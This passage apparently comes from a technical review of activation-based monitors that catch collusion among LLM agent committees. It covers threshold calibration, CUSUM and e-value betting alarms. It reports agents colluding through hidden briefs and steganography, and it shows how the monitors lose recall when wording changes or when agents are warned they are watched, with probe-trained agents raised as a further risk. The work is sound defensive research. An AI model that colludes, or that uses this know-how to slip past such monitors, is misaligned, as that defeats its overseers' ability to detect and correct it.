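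The runs treated as honest when setting the threshold must also contain no collusion. If 19 of the 1,900 runs contained unnoticed collusion, and those 19 had the highest scores, the threshold would equal the lowest of their scores. The monitor would then miss any new collusion that scored below it.

### New wordings and new tasks

Calibration fails when new honest runs differ from the ones used to set the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman found that a change of wording is enough to cause this. On wordings new to the probe, honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected, so the usual threshold produced a higher false alarm rate than intended.

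They fixed this by setting the threshold on honest runs with a wording they had kept out of the probe's training data. The calibration scores then contain the same kind of shift as the test scores. The false alarm rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1%, and 5.6% for a target of 5%. The monitor still caught 86% of the collusion attempts. But the same person wrote all five wordings, so a system prompt from a different company might shift the scores by more than this threshold allows for.

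The error was larger when the researchers moved the whole monitor to a new task. A threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% when the monitor moved from committees to code review, and 4.0% in the other direction. The ranking was almost as good as before. If honest scores are normally distributed, an increase in those scores of only 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations would explain these error rates. At these rates, the hospital group would get 50 or 80 false alarms a day instead of 20.

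Mohsin and Rahman recommend recalibrating on honest runs of the new task, which requires no examples of collusion. A 1% threshold needs at least 99 of these runs, so the operator would have no calibrated alarm when agents first start a new kind of work.

### Adding up evidence over rounds

Rose and colleagues conclude from the weak TRANSFER result that checking a run once is not enough at strict thresholds, and suggest accumulating evidence over time. A monitor could do this with a running average of an agent's scores, but honest rounds at the start would dilute the evidence from later ones. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") avoids this problem. It adds up the amounts by which the scores exceed an allowance, and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

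Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

Here sₜ is the score in round t and k is the allowance, usually half the rise the operator expects collusion to cause. In the example below, an agent starts colluding in round 4, which raises its scores by about 2, and k is 1.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Running average | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
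| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

At round 6, the running average is still well below the agent's recent scores, while CUSUM has risen every round since the collusion began.

Checking after every round gives an honest run more chances to raise an alarm. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 3.9% over four rounds and 63% over 100. Mohsin and Rahman avoid this by setting the threshold so that only 1% of honest runs would raise even one alarm. Their threshold is valid for conversations of the same length as those they calibrated on, so an agent that works for days would need another method.

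### Betting against honesty

Rose and colleagues propose such a method in the revised version. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the agents are honest. The monitor starts with $1 and stakes all its money in every round. If the agents are honest, each dollar staked returns at most $1 on average, so the chance that the money ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at $100 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every round and has not decided in advance when to stop.

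The payout on a $1 bet is called an e-value. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, define it as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. They also show how to calculate one from a p-value, which in this case measures how unusual a round would be for honest agents. An honest round has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less, for example. Rose and colleagues use one of the formulas from that paper:

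F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

At p = 0.01, ln p is −4.605, so the top of the fraction is 0.944, the bottom is 0.212 and the result is about 4.45. Other p-values give the following payouts:

| p-value of the round | The monitor's money is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 0.05 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 4.45 |
| 0.001 | 20.8 |

If every round has a p-value of 0.01, the monitor has $4.45 after one round, $19.81 after two, $88 after three and $392 after four, when it raises an alarm. A monitor that checked only once could have raised an alarm at p = 0.01 after the first round, so being able to keep checking delays the alarm by three rounds in this case.

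Collusion that starts late takes longer to detect, because the monitor loses money in ordinary rounds. After ten rounds with a p-value of 0.5, it has about one cent left, and it then needs seven rounds at p = 0.01 to raise an alarm instead of four. CUSUM avoids this because its total never falls below zero, but it lacks the guarantee about false alarms.

### From raw scores to p-values

The formula F works only on p-values, so the operator first has to rank each round's score against the same round in honest runs:

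p = (1 + number of honest runs that score at least as high) / (number of honest runs + 1)

With CORE's 50 honest control runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the largest possible payout is 2.98. Even if a group outscored every honest run in every round, the monitor would need five rounds to reach $100, and CORE has only three rounds of public discussion. An alarm within three rounds would require at least 107 honest runs.

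Rose and colleagues' formula for the method applies F directly to the group's score, which does not work without this ranking. A Peak Suspicion score of 2.9 would give a payout of 0.36, so the monitor would lose money on a highly suspicious round. The payout for a negative score would be undefined, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The researchers note that the score needs to be normalised first, but they give the condition for e-values instead of the one for p-values.

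They also propose to stop monitoring and report no collusion if the money falls to a lower limit β, and write that this keeps the share of missed collusion at or below β. The rules of the bet don't guarantee that, because they only restrict what happens when agents are honest. Suppose β is 0.05 and the detector cannot distinguish a colluding group from an honest one, so its p-values are around 0.5. The money would fall below five cents after seven rounds, and the monitor would clear the group. An operator could drop the lower limit and keep the protection against false alarms. Rose and colleagues leave implementing and testing the whole method to future work.

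### When rounds are not independent

Multiplying the payouts is valid if the rounds are independent, or if each p-value is valid given everything that happened before it. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) states the second condition formally. Conversations are likely to violate both conditions. An agent's activations reflect the whole conversation so far, so if an honest committee has a high score in round 1, perhaps because of a heated argument, it will probably have a high score in round 2 too.

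In the extreme case, an honest run would have the same p-value in every round. Any run with a p-value below about 0.018 would reach $100 within four rounds, so the false alarm rate would be 1.8% instead of 1%. Over ten rounds, it would be 6.3%. The operator could reduce the problem by calculating one p-value for each complete run and betting on a series of separate runs by the same agents. This method would suit a committee that meets every day, but it could not stop the first bad decision.

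Separate runs would still share the honest runs used for calibration. If those honest runs happen to have low scores, every new run looks more suspicious than it should. Bates and colleagues show how this error can build up in Fisher's method, which combines p-values. When both sets are large and there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. They propose more conservative p-values that, with a chosen level of confidence, are valid for the particular calibration set the operator has.

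Accumulating evidence may not be worth the effort if the signal is already strong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single calibrated threshold with two monitors based on betting. The scores came from separate models that checked mathematical solutions or looked for harmful content in the output of a single model. The simple threshold was competitive at catching bad outputs and raised its alarms earlier, on average about halfway through the mathematical solutions. With one model, one of the betting monitors exceeded its false alarm limit at the 5% and 10% settings. None of these tests used activations or groups of agents, and the researchers stress that the quality of the signal limits how well any monitor can perform.

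### A live alarm

Mohsin and Rahman tested an alarm that compares the committee's Peak Suspicion score with the threshold after each round of discussion. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts before the vote, and the actual false alarm rate was 0.8%. The median delay was zero rounds, so the alarm usually went off in the same round that the brief arrived.

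This alarm uses only the latest round instead of adding up scores across rounds. That works because the score mostly reflects the brief, which raises the score at once and then stays in the agent's context. Adding up scores would help more with a weaker signal, like the one on TRANSFER, but neither study reports how much recall it would recover there.

The 93% recall is higher than the 86% the researchers report for thresholds set on an unseen wording, even though it comes with a slightly lower false alarm rate. Raising a threshold on the same scores can't increase recall, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the monitor. The 86% is the safer guide for an operator who can't predict the wording of future instructions.

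The alarm can go off before the agents have acted, so pausing the vote to investigate is easier to justify than removing an agent automatically.

### Agents that know about the monitor

Agents may behave differently if they know that someone is reading their activations. Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) studied this in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*. According to Mohsin and Rahman's summary, a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer colluders after they were warned, although its AUROC barely changed.

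Mohsin and Rahman found a similar loss of recall on their own benchmark. They kept the same probe and threshold and combined the scores with CA-GLR, one of the two scan statistics.

| What the agents were told | Collusion caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing about monitoring | 87% |
| A monitor reads their messages and internal states | 71% |
| The same, and colluders should try to avoid detection | 55% |

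Most of the loss came from a drop in all the agents' scores, which also cut false alarms to almost zero. Suppose honest runs have an average score of 0 and collusion runs an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and catches 75% of the collusion. If every score falls by 0.5, the same threshold gives 0.2% false alarms and catches only 57% of the collusion. The AUROC stays at 0.98 because the order of the runs has not changed.

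Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. For calibration, the warning is like any other change of wording, so an operator who tells agents about the monitor should set the threshold on honest runs that include the same warning. If the hospital group normally gets 20 false alarms a day and suddenly gets none, its scores have probably shifted and the threshold needs checking.

In the revised version, Rose and colleagues ran a related test with Qwen3-32B in which they told all agents that they were being evaluated. The agents still colluded. The table shows the average AUROC on TRANSFER and STEGO.

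| Method | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Deception Split | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Four of the five methods lost between 0.03 and 0.07, and Activation Alignment improved. Rose and colleagues call the overall loss small, but they do not report recall at a fixed threshold, where Mohsin and Rahman found most of the damage. In both studies, the agents learned about the monitoring or evaluation only from their prompts. Neither study tested agents trained against a probe. Such training could change the ranking itself, which a new threshold would not fix.
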